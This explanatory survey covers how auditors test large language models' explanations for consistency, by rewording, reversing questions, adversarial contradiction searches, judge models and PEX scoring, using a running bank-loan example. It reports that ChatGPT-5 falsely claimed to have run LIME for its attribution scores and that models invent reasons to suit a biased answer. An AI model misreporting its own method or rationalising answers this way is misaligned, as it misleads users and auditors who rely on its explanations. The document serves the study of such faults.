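In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each question and discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. A judge model then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and a second program checked that each implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, they agreed in 92–98% of cases that the two questions asked exactly the same thing.

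The study tested 13 models' answers to factual and mathematical questions, with randomness switched off, but did not examine their explanations. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but depending on the model and the subject, up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting answers.

Other measurements of how consistent answers are vary widely. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15–30% of multiple-choice questions received at least two different answers across rewordings. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept the same moral verdict in 90–100% of cases. This is weak evidence of progress, because the test had only ten pairs of questions.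 A single changed verdict lowers the score by ten percentage points, and the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite a finding that adding "Please answer this question" to a request can make a model less accurate.

These figures matter to someone studying explanations because a model that changes its answer will normally change its reasons too. They don't measure how often the reasons change while the answer stays the same, which is harder to notice and on which there is less evidence. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) compared a model's medical reasoning before and after changing only the patient's pronouns. Most of the reasoning stayed very similar, but in a minority of cases it diverged sharply. Sometimes the model attributed the diagnosis to a different symptom, and sometimes it added or dropped a diagnostic step although the outcome was identical. Changing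 a pronoun can change more than the wording, because pronouns can carry medical information. Still, the bank's auditor would want to know something similar. If the model cites Ana's debts when the file uses "she" and her short time in the job when it uses "he", the refusals alone would not reveal the problem.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared explanations directly. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera sold by two shops. The researchers asked three models to make these decisions and score how much each field of the records had contributed. They used three kinds of request: a plain one, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They then compared the model's rankings of the fields, using a correlation that is 1 when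 two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

For Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation was often between 0 and 0.5, while for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling can explain little of the disagreement. But the requests differed in more than wording. The worked examples contained sample explanations that a model may have imitated, so ordinary rewording would probably cause less variation.

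### Asking for one reason in two formats

An auditor can also ask for the reasons behind a decision in two different forms and check that they fit together. Teofili and colleagues asked each model for scores and for a counterfactual, in this case a version of the records with a few values altered so that the answer would change. If the model believes its own scores, it should usually alter the fields that it scored highly. The researchers measured this as:

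alignment = total score of the fields that the model altered / total score of all fields

Suppose the bank's model gives Ana's debts a score of 60, her income 20, her time in the job 15 and her postcode 5. When the model is asked what would have led to an approval, its answer is that she would have needed two years in her job. The alignment is 15/100, or 0.15. It would have been 0.60 if the answer had been that she needed lower debts.

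When the models scored whole fields, average alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.78, depending on the model and the kind of request. When they scored individual words, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.25. On average, no more than 5% of the words a model changed were among those it had rated most important.

Low alignment does not always mean that two explanations contradict each other. Ana's debts could be the main reason she was refused, even if a longer time in the job would have reversed the decision. Pawar and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They altered inputs to measure which factors changed a model's decision when altered and which preserved it when everything else was missing. For the adviser recommendations, the two rankings of the cited factors correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35. A model that gives different answers to "what mattered most?" and "what would have to change?" may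 therefore be right both times. Alignment based on word-level scores can also be low simply because a counterfactual changes few words. One that changes two words out of fifty can capture a large share of the total score only if the model concentrated its scores on those words.

The test is stricter when the model is asked for the same thing in both formats. Teofili and colleagues compared a model's scores for whole fields with the average of its scores for the words inside them. The correlation between the two rankings was often close to zero. Averaging can hide one decisive word in a long product title, so some disagreement was inevitable, but averaging alone can hardly explain near-zero agreement. The bank could run a simple version of this test by asking for Ana's reasons once as a ranked list and once as a short letter, then checking that the letter names the top factor on the list.

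The researchers also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores, collecting 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a standard attribution method that tests many altered copies of the input. It had not, and in several replies it conceded that the figures were "illustrative placeholders". Llama described a different method from one record to the next. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb that counted differences between the records' fields against a match, and added that it had not run a formal algorithm. Auditors should not assume that precise-looking scores come from a calculation.

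### Asking related questions about one case

Related questions can expose a stock explanation that repeating the same question would miss, because the model has to apply its explanation to something else. For example, when the bank's model cites Ana's budget, the auditor can ask how much she has left each month.

Thinking of good questions takes time, and an auditor may have hundreds of explanations to examine. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automates this work. The program takes a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and breaks the text into short statements with a subject, a verb and an object. It then combines statements that share a term into a yes-or-no question and works out which answer would be consistent with the explanation.

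In one of their examples, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donated items for auction and a Sikh guest handed out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model replied that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and then chose the Sikh guest. The program produced a follow-up question about whether donating items implies giving them. To be consistent with its explanation, the model would have to answer yes, which would make it hard to justify leaving out the Jewish guest.

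Villa and colleagues had people rate the questions. With the best version of the program, 45% of attempts produced a question that could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. Another 30% produced no usable output, which software can detect and discard. Of the remaining questions, about 64% met both criteria. When the researchers simply asked a language model to write the questions, fewer attempts failed this way, but only about 41% of the rest met both criteria.

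So even with the better method, roughly a third of the questions that reached the model would be flawed. If the program expects the wrong answer, a consistent model will seem to contradict itself, so someone has to read each apparent contradiction before counting it. The test was also small, with 20 starting questions, and it rated the questions without measuring how many contradictions they uncovered. It did find that explanations with more sentences led to better questions. An explanation like "Her debts are too high" gives an auditor little to ask about, so it is worth asking the model for a fuller one first.

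### Reversing the question

Some pairs of questions have answers that logically depend on each other. For example, an auditor can ask a model in one conversation whether Ana is a riskier borrower than Ben, and in another whether Ben is a riskier borrower than Ana. If the model answers "yes" both times, the auditor has found a contradiction without reading either explanation. The explanations then show how the model argued for both sides. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) distinguishes this kind of conflict from those caused by randomness or rewording.

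Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran the test on a large scale. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions comparing things such as the release dates of films or the locations of places, and gave them to 15 leading models of the time and one model without the usual further training. Each model answered every question ten times, writing out its reasoning before its answer, so the study compares chains of thought rather than post-hoc explanations.

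In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and it correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and it wrongly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

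The researchers counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, so at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer. The model also had to lean towards yes or towards no across the group of similar questions. Finally, this leaning had to favor the wrong answer on the question the model usually got wrong. These conditions exclude most chance contradictions, so the results measure systematic bias.

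| Model | Share of pairs that met the conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates represent only seven pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ambiguous questions could account for all of them. Arcuschin and colleagues worked to remove ambiguity, which cut the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the final questions are still ambiguous, which would be nearly 100 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate is much too high for ambiguity to explain. Some of the cases were also due to chance in sampling. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lower rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer met the conditions.

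More reasoning did not always help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when allowed to reason for much longer. With a short reasoning limit, it sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information, but with a long one it went on to invent reasons to answer yes or no.

The explanations contradicted each other in two main ways. Often the model changed its facts, for example by giving a film one release date in one answer and another in the reversed one. In other cases it kept the facts and switched the argument, as Gemini did with the salt flat. For the typical model, about 52% of the flagged pairs involved changed facts alone and 18% involved a switched argument with no changed facts.

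A changed fact doesn't necessarily show that an explanation misrepresents the model's reasoning. The wording of a question may affect what the model recalls, and the model may then actually reason from a wrong date. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the pattern, because the errors tend to favour whichever answer the model already leaned towards. They also found that this leaning was partly detectable inside the models before any reasoning had appeared. Switched arguments are stronger evidence, because differences in recall can't explain them when the model recalls the same facts both times.

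For the bank, the test would show whether the model's standards depend on who comes first. If it calls Ana riskier because of her short time in the job, and then calls Ben riskier because of his debts when the order is reversed, it is choosing the criterion to suit the answer. Both applicants have been in their jobs for eight months, so the auditor could see immediately that Ana's short time in the job does not make her riskier than Ben. But lending decisions, unlike film release dates, can't be checked against a list of correct answers, and a reasonable loan officer could find the two applicants equally risky, so the request should allow "about the same" as a reply. When Arcuschin and colleagues let models decline to choose, the rates fell slightly for most of them but did not reach zero.

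### Searching for contradictions

All the methods so far find a conflict only if the auditor happens to ask a question that exposes it. An adversarial search starts from an explanation, constructs a statement that would contradict it, and looks for an input that makes the model generate that statement.

Camburu and colleagues built the first search of this kind for written explanations. The model they tested took a premise and a hypothesis, classified the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither, and generated an explanation. For example, it classified the premise "A family walking with a soldier" as implying the hypothesis "A group of people strolling", and gave the explanation "A family is a group of people." The search then took four steps.

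1. **Split the input into a fixed part and a variable part.** The researchers kept the premise, so that both explanations would be about the same situation, and let the hypothesis vary. Where an explanation concerns general facts, the whole input can vary.
2. **Write statements that contradict the explanation.** A program removed the word "not" wherever it appeared. It also moved the explanation's key terms into sentence patterns that typically accompany a different answer. "X is Y" usually explains why a premise implies a hypothesis and "X is not Y" why it contradicts one, so the program could write "A family is not a group of people".
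3. **Find an input that might elicit one of those statements.** The original model goes from a premise and a hypothesis to an explanation. The researchers trained a reverse model to go from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis. Given the false statement about families, it proposed "A group of people walking down a street".
4. **Put the new input to the original model.** The model now decided that the premise contradicted the hypothesis, and explained: "A family is not a group of people." The search counted a success only when the new explanation matched one of the statements from step 2 word for word.

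The program's statements were often clumsy, such as "dog is not animal", but this did little harm because the reverse model was trained on hypotheses written by people and tended to produce sensible ones even from a garbled explanation.

The search started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations. Many pairs repeated the same two explanations, reached through different hypotheses, and removing the duplicates left 540. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 82% used a realistic hypothesis. Most of the others had a word repeated in the wrong place. This suggests that about 443 of the distinct pairs had realistic inputs, equal to 4.51% of the number of test items. The true number was probably higher, because the exact match in step 4 missed any contradiction that the model worded differently.

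Camburu and colleagues tested whether a person could find the same contradictions by reading, without the program. They read the first 50 explanations, then 20 that mentioned women and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding. They chose those topics because the program had found contradictions about them. They found no contradictions by reading. They also tried a few trick hypotheses from earlier research, and the model handled them well.

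These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from a small model built for a single task. The search was also slow, and its sentence patterns suited only one dataset. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) kept the reverse model but replaced the patterns with three general rules. Its search, eKnowIA, adds or removes a negation, swaps an adjective or adverb for its opposite, or replaces the last noun of the sentence with an unrelated one. It takes the opposites and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts.

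The researchers ran both searches on a newer model called WT5-base.

| | Original search | eKnowIA |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 days | 40 minutes |
| Contradicting statements tried | about 24 million | about 88,000 |
| Contradictions found | 384 | 1,494 |
| Share of test items with at least one | 2.19% | 12.88% |

In one contradiction, a man was riding a dirt bike in the desert. The model accepted the statement that he was on a motorbike because "A dirt bike is a motorbike", but rejected the statement that he was riding a motorbike because "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". The two statements mean almost the same thing, so a user could easily have seen both answers. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) extended this kind of search to systems that answer questions about images, where small edits to the question or the image often led to inconsistent explanations.

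Jang and colleagues also had people rate the explanations, and found that better ratings did not guarantee fewer contradictions. On a set of common-sense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations 0.55 out of 1 and those of a model called CAGE 0.43, yet the search found contradictions for 0.95% of items with WT5-base and 0.42% with CAGE. This comparison rests on very little data, since the WT5-base figure represents only 13 contradictions. On the sentence task, a model called NILE had slightly better ratings than WT5-base and far fewer contradictions, 3.13% against 12.88%. Ratings and contradictions may well be related in general, but the bank could not use good ratings as a substitute for a search.

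An auditor could adapt the method to the bank. If the model explained Ana's refusal by calling eight months in a job unstable, the contradicting statement would be that eight months is stable. The auditor would then look for an applicant who might prompt the model to write that, perhaps someone with a high income, no debts and eight months in the job. A capable language model could probably suggest such applicants, so the auditor would not have to train a reverse model. Word-for-word matching would not work because current models vary their phrasing too much, so the auditor would need another way to decide whether two explanations conflict.

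### Search results and ordinary use

The 12.88% success rate depends on the search as much as on the model, so it is not the share of users who will receive contradictory explanations. The two searches in the table used the same model and test items, but one succeeded about six times as often as the other. It found roughly one contradiction per 59 statements tried, compared with one per 62,500 for the other. Both searches also chose inputs that seemed likely to produce contradictions, which ordinary users do not do. When Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions by reading, they found none and took this as a sign that contradictions were not frequent.

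A search for contradictory explanations establishes a minimum number of contradictions, because each one it finds is real if the two explanations truly conflict. If the input is realistic, somebody might send it. A search that finds no contradictions does not show that there are none.

Rare contradictions can still matter to an organisation that makes many decisions. Suppose that for one application in 10,000, the bank's model describes eight months in a job as stable, contradicting its usual explanation. An auditor who read 200 explanations at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing such a case. A bank that handled 50,000 applications a year would send out about five of these explanations, and it might have refused other applicants for the opposite reason. Searching for contradictions is the practical way to find an example, but finding one does not establish whether the rate is one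 in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

To estimate how often applicants are affected, the auditor should draw real files at random and repeat or reword the requests for those. The method used by Arcuschin and colleagues falls between the two approaches. They worded their questions naturally, without trying to trick the models, but they generated the questions for the study and chose pairs with similar values, such as films released close together. The rates they found would probably differ for questions that people actually ask. They conclude that written reasoning is more useful for identifying outputs to distrust than for certifying outputs as sound. A single contradiction about stable employment would be enough reason for the bank's auditor to require further evidence before accepting that explanation, however rarely applicants encounter it.

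## Deciding whether two explanations conflict

An auditor who repeats, rewords and reverses questions soon has thousands of pairs of explanations. A program or a person has to pick out the pairs that conflict, and both make mistakes. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in workplace policies, gives a useful definition. Two rules contradict each other if both apply to some situation and nobody in that situation could obey both. A generous leave policy for professors and a strict one for temporary staff do not conflict, because no employee falls under both.

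Two explanations can contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. Some invented pairs of explanations show why conflicts can be hard to judge.

| One explanation | Another explanation | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Her debts are too high. | She has not been in her job long enough. | No, they emphasise different reasons. |
| Eight months in a job is stable. | Eight months in a job is not stable. | Not if one is about permanent contracts and the other about temporary ones. |
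| Her debt payments are 30% of her income. | She pays €1,000 a month out of €2,500. | Yes, because €1,000 is 40% of €2,500. |
| She has no unsecured debt. | She owes money on a credit card. | Yes, because credit-card debt is normally unsecured. |

### Matching words and sentences

Camburu and colleagues used word-for-word matching, which misses any contradiction not on its prepared list. They never added "not" to an explanation, because that can produce ungrammatical sentences, and they discarded the 2.6% of test items for which their program could not write a contradicting statement. Of the pairs in the table, such a list would probably catch only the one about eight months in a job, which may be harmless.

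An exact match can also be a false alarm. One published example pairs "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" with "A man is a prisoner". Strictly, both can be true, because the man may be a prisoner even if the description doesn't establish that he is.

Entailment classifiers handle rewording better. Developers train them on sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). The classifiers take little compute to run, but they raise many false alarms. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested one on contradictions within legal documents. It found 81.6% of the real contradictions (its recall), but only 37.3% of its flags were correct (its precision). A judge model had a recall of 76.3% and a precision of 74.4%. Combining the two worked best, with 92% of decisions correct.

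Classifiers also work much better on single sentences than on long texts. An auditor could split each explanation into sentences, but this might separate a sentence about eight months in a job from the earlier remark that the contract was temporary.

### Judge models

A judge model can decide whether two explanations conflict by reading both in full, along with instructions about what counts as a conflict. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) measured how well GPT-4o mini made such judgments on several kinds of text.

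| Texts compared | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of simple sentences | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| Factual claims and evidence | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| A passage and six claims about it | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| Documents and their revised versions | 78.7% | 95.1% |
| Wikipedia passages that really contradict each other | 67.4% | not measured |

The judge found 75.2% of the explicit Wikipedia contradictions but only 53.6% of those that required some reasoning. It might therefore miss the conflict between "30% of her income" and "€1,000 a month out of €2,500". In the revised documents, it typically missed contradictions between passages that differed only in one name or number, detecting the difference but classing it as unimportant. That would be a serious fault at a bank with a 35% debt limit, where changing 34% to 36% can reverse a decision.

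Most of the judge's false alarms on simple sentences came from neutral pairs. With factual claims, it reported a conflict for 30.7% of claims that the evidence neither supported nor refuted, compared with 11.3% of claims that the evidence supported. Explanations that only emphasise different reasons are also neutral pairs, so an auditor should expect many false alarms about them. Filtering out the judge's less confident verdicts would not help, because its stated confidence was at least 0.85 for every conflict it reported in the sentence and claim tests, whether or not it was right.

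Stricter instructions did not solve the problem either. Zahweh and colleagues told a second judge to report a conflict only if both texts gave incompatible values for the same attribute of the same thing at the same time. The judge still flagged 49% of the neutral pairs of simple sentences. Its recall also fell from 86.3% to 52.0% as the number of claims rose from one to six, because the instructions led it to compare only one pair of claims. For long explanations, the auditor should have the judge check each claim in turn.

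More context can prevent false alarms. Sami and colleagues found that a rule often seems to contradict another only because its exception is in the next sentence. When they showed the judge the five clauses before and after each rule, false alarms fell from 29 to 5. The bank's auditor should likewise give the judge Ana's file, the full text of both explanations, and the bank's lending policy.

If the context is missing, the auditor can ask whether one more sentence would reconcile the explanations. "Her debts are too high" and "Her debts are manageable" are compatible if she can manage her current payments but not another €150 a month. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) had models write such sentences and a judge check whether they removed the conflict. For an audit, the added sentence must also be true, because one that cites a rule the bank does not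 have only hides the contradiction.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), Claude and Gemini each agreed with a person on about 95% of 400 decisions about whether a piece of reasoning was fully correct. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, compared with 0.92 between two people on a smaller set. Even so, Claude accepted a solution that treated 18.13 as above a threshold of 18.5.

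Other AI models are unsuitable for judging whether two explanations conflict. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that open-weight models trained only to follow instructions almost entirely failed to recognise contradictions in chains of logical statements. Models trained to reason did better, but none was reliable.

The choice of judge can also change the result. In *NotAI.AI* (2026), two judges compared the same 500 explanations with the evidence behind them. One found 0.139 contradictions per explanation and the other 0.002, about seventy times fewer. On one criterion they agreed 94.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.13 because both passed nearly every explanation and would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance.

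A judge may give different labels to the same text on different runs. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) ran the same judge twice on 200 texts, and the final label was the same for 81.5% of them. An auditor who plans to quote a contradiction should run the judge several times and then read both explanations.

### Comparing verdicts with reasons

Judge models can also check whether an explanation fits the answer it accompanies. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half of them faulty, and asked whether each met a written requirement. One prompt asked for a yes or no and a reason, and another also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no.

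GPT-4o then read each verdict with its reason and labelled the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. It was instructed to ignore whether the verdict was right. For each contradiction, it recorded the direction and a short piece of evidence that a person could check.

| Model | Contradictions | "No" with favourable reasons | "Yes" with critical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
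| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's contradictions were more evenly split. Each program had two prompts, so the totals are roughly 2% of GPT-4o's replies and 6% of Mistral's. Asking for a correction made GPT-4o's reasons less consistent with its verdicts on all three sets of programs, but made Gemini's more consistent on two of them.

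The direction of a contradiction would matter to the bank. A refusal with favourable reasons gives Ana grounds to complain, while an approval with critical reasons suggests the bank may be lending to people its model rates as risky.

Jin and Chen also report totals that combine contradictory and unclear reasons. For Gemini, the combined total is 313, more than twice its 147 contradictions. An auditor should keep the two apart, because an unclear reason does not contradict anything. The results also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o, and Jin and Chen do not report checking its labels against human ones. GPT-4o also judged its own replies, and since models can favour their own writing, its low count may be an underestimate.

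Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, tested judges against known labels, using 60 transcripts of models reasoning and then answering. Santano had inserted inconsistencies into many of the transcripts, and instructed the judges not to count hedging, or weighing several options before settling on one, as inconsistency.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 96% |
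| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39% | 92% |

Even the best judge mislabeled all five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself. The sample is very small, and Santano suggests that these examples may have been too subtle. Judges seem to do better when they only have to decide whether the reasoning leads to a different answer from the one given. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports recall above 85% and precision above 90% on that task, based on 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

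### Correcting the measured rate

Because a judge makes errors, the share of pairs it flags differs from the share that really conflict. Suppose the auditor draws 1,500 random pairs of the bank's explanations and the judge flags 12% of them. To measure the judge's errors, the auditor also has people label a separate calibration set. In that set, the judge flags 80% of the real conflicts, which is its recall, or sensitivity. It also wrongly flags 5% of the pairs that don't conflict, so its specificity is 95%.

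If r is the true share of pairs that conflict, the judge should flag 80% of r and 5% of the rest:

0.12 = 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r)

r = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 ≈ 0.093

The corrected rate is therefore about 9.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

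Applied to the 1,500 pairs, it gives these estimates:

| | Real conflicts | Harmless pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 112 | 68 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 1,292 | 1,320 |
| Total | 140 | 1,360 | 1,500 |

Only 112 of the 180 flagged pairs, about 62%, actually conflict. The formula gives no way to tell which ones, and a reviewer who read every flagged pair would still miss 28 conflicts among the unflagged pairs.

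The corrected rate can be very uncertain if the calibration set is small. If the 95% specificity came from 100 harmless pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The corrected rate would then range from about 1% to 13%, even if the other figures were exact. With 1,000 harmless pairs, the range would narrow to about 7–11%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating such intervals and for choosing a calibration set that narrows them.

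*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. In the calibration set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly labelled 91 of 94 other pairs as not similar. To calculate the uncertainty, the study repeated the correction 10,000 times, resampling the papers and the error rates. The judge's expected false alarm rate was 3.2%, so whenever it labelled a smaller share of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative number, which the study recorded as zero.

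They also had to assume that the judge made errors at the same rate across all 65,704 pairs in the study. The bank's auditor would make a similar assumption by calibrating the judge on contradictions written for that purpose. These may be easier to spot than natural ones, just as simple sentences were easier for GPT-4o mini than Wikipedia text. If the judge really caught only 60% of the bank's conflicts, the corrected rate would be 12.7% instead of 9.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration set for another model requires the same kind of assumption. A judge calibrated on one bank's explanations may make different errors on another's.

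The formula also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity falls towards 1, the denominator approaches zero and small errors produce huge changes in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault in a company's AI agents and flagged nothing in one batch. It concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate.

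The human labels are uncertain too. To choose a judge, the study of reconciliation used a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences, and kept only the pairs on which at least 80% agreed. Doing this would give an auditor a cleaner calibration set, but it would leave out the ambiguous pairs on which judges are most likely to make mistakes. It would be better for the auditor to have two people label every pair, and to report how often they disagree.

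### Whether people notice contradictions

Applicants and loan officers also read explanations, usually without a judge model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied how explanations and contradictions affect how willing people are to accept an answer.

In one study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in 9 of those the participant's final answer was also wrong. People who noticed contradictions often investigated further. When ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, one participant checked the facts over three more exchanges and reached the right answer.

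The second study was an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight difficult factual questions, with a prepared reply from a fictional AI system called Theta to help. Half of the replies were wrong. The researchers also varied whether a reply included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Without sources, people gave the same answer as Theta this often:

| Theta's reply | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
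|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. People often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them in Brazil. Contradictions seem to make people more cautious, but people still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not.

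Only three replies contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also did not measure how many participants noticed the contradictions. They expected that most people could notice them, because the replies were short and needed no special knowledge, but warned that contradictions in long or technical replies might have little effect.

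Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often readers notice errors in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, an AI model's moral verdict on it, and the model's reasoning, into which they had sometimes inserted errors. They then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. When it contained a contradiction, 69.0% said yes, but 15.5% said yes even when it was sound, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. People who hadn't been asked to look for errors, such as someone skimming a letter from the bank, would presumably notice fewer.

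Across all the texts, people also reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%). People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who noticed an error gave an average rating of 1.99.

Ordinary readers would therefore make poor judges for the bank's audit. At the rates that Park and colleagues measured, they would find about 97 of the 140 real conflicts in the 1,500 pairs but would also flag about 211 harmless pairs, so fewer than a third of their flags would be correct. Six AI models found 70–94% of the contradictions in the same moral reasoning. Trained people do better than these crowd workers, and two annotators who checked the inserted errors agreed closely (kappa 0.84). People who know lending should label the auditor's calibration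 set, since they would also recognise that credit-card debt is unsecured.

In both experiments, each contradiction was within a single text. Ana sees only her letter and Ben sees only his, so neither can notice if the bank's model describes eight months in a job as unstable in her letter and stable in his. A loan officer who sees both explanations may benefit from a warning. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) suggests telling people about a conflict before they read the explanations, so that they do not base their judgement on the first one.

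*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more explanations persuaded people that an answer was correct, the worse people were at recognising wrong answers. If the bank removed contradictions from its model's explanations without correcting the model's bad decisions, loan officers would lose one of the few signs that something was wrong.

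## Scoring an explanation against its own answer

A judge model can flag an explanation that seems to argue against its answer, but it relies on its own reading of the text, and the model that wrote the explanation may treat the same words differently. Researchers have therefore built scores from the audited model's own behaviour. The PEX score measures whether reading the explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. Attribution scores measure whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input. Both kinds of score require measurements from the model as well as the text, but they need only one case, so the bank's auditor could score Ana's explanation without finding a second applicant or a second question.

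### Measuring support with PEX

PEX stands for prediction-explanation consistency. Zhao and Daumé built it on the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives the standard definition for evidence e and two rival hypotheses h and h′:

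weight of evidence = log [ p(e | h) / p(e | h′) ]

The result is positive if the evidence is more likely under h, negative if it is more likely under h′, and zero if it is equally likely under both. In PEX, the hypotheses are the model's answer a and the opposite answer ¬a, and the evidence is the explanation:

C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a) ]

The top line is the probability that the model writes this explanation after giving its actual answer, and the bottom line is the probability that it writes it after giving the opposite answer. An explanation that cites a hotel review's positive language scores zero if the model is equally likely to write it after calling the review genuine as after calling it fake.

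This version is hard to use. The probability of a whole explanation is a product of dozens of factors, so it depends on the length of the text, and Zhao and Daumé consider it a less reliable estimate than the probability of a one-word answer. Bayes' rule turns the formula into one that needs only the answers:

C(e) = log [ M(a | q, e) / M(¬a | q, e) ] − log [ M(a | q) / M(¬a | q) ]

The first term is the log-odds of the answer with the explanation in the prompt, and the second is the log-odds without it. Zhao and Daumé used this version in their experiments. They showed the model the question again with its own explanation added as an "analysis" and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. The two formulas agree only if the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule across differently worded prompts, which language models aren't guaranteed to do.

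Suppose a model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.60 when it reads a review, and 0.55 when it reads the review together with its own explanation. With natural logarithms, the score is:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) − ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.201 − 0.405 ≈ −0.20

The model would still answer "deceptive", but its explanation has made it slightly more likely to answer "truthful". The explanation is therefore evidence against the answer, at least for this model.

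A person might not notice such a conflict. In one of Zhao and Daumé's examples, a model judged a hotel review truthful and gave as one reason that the reviewer mentioned an alternative hotel. An honest guest might well do that, but comparisons with other hotels often went with the answer "deceptive", so the explanation scored badly.

### How many explanations failed

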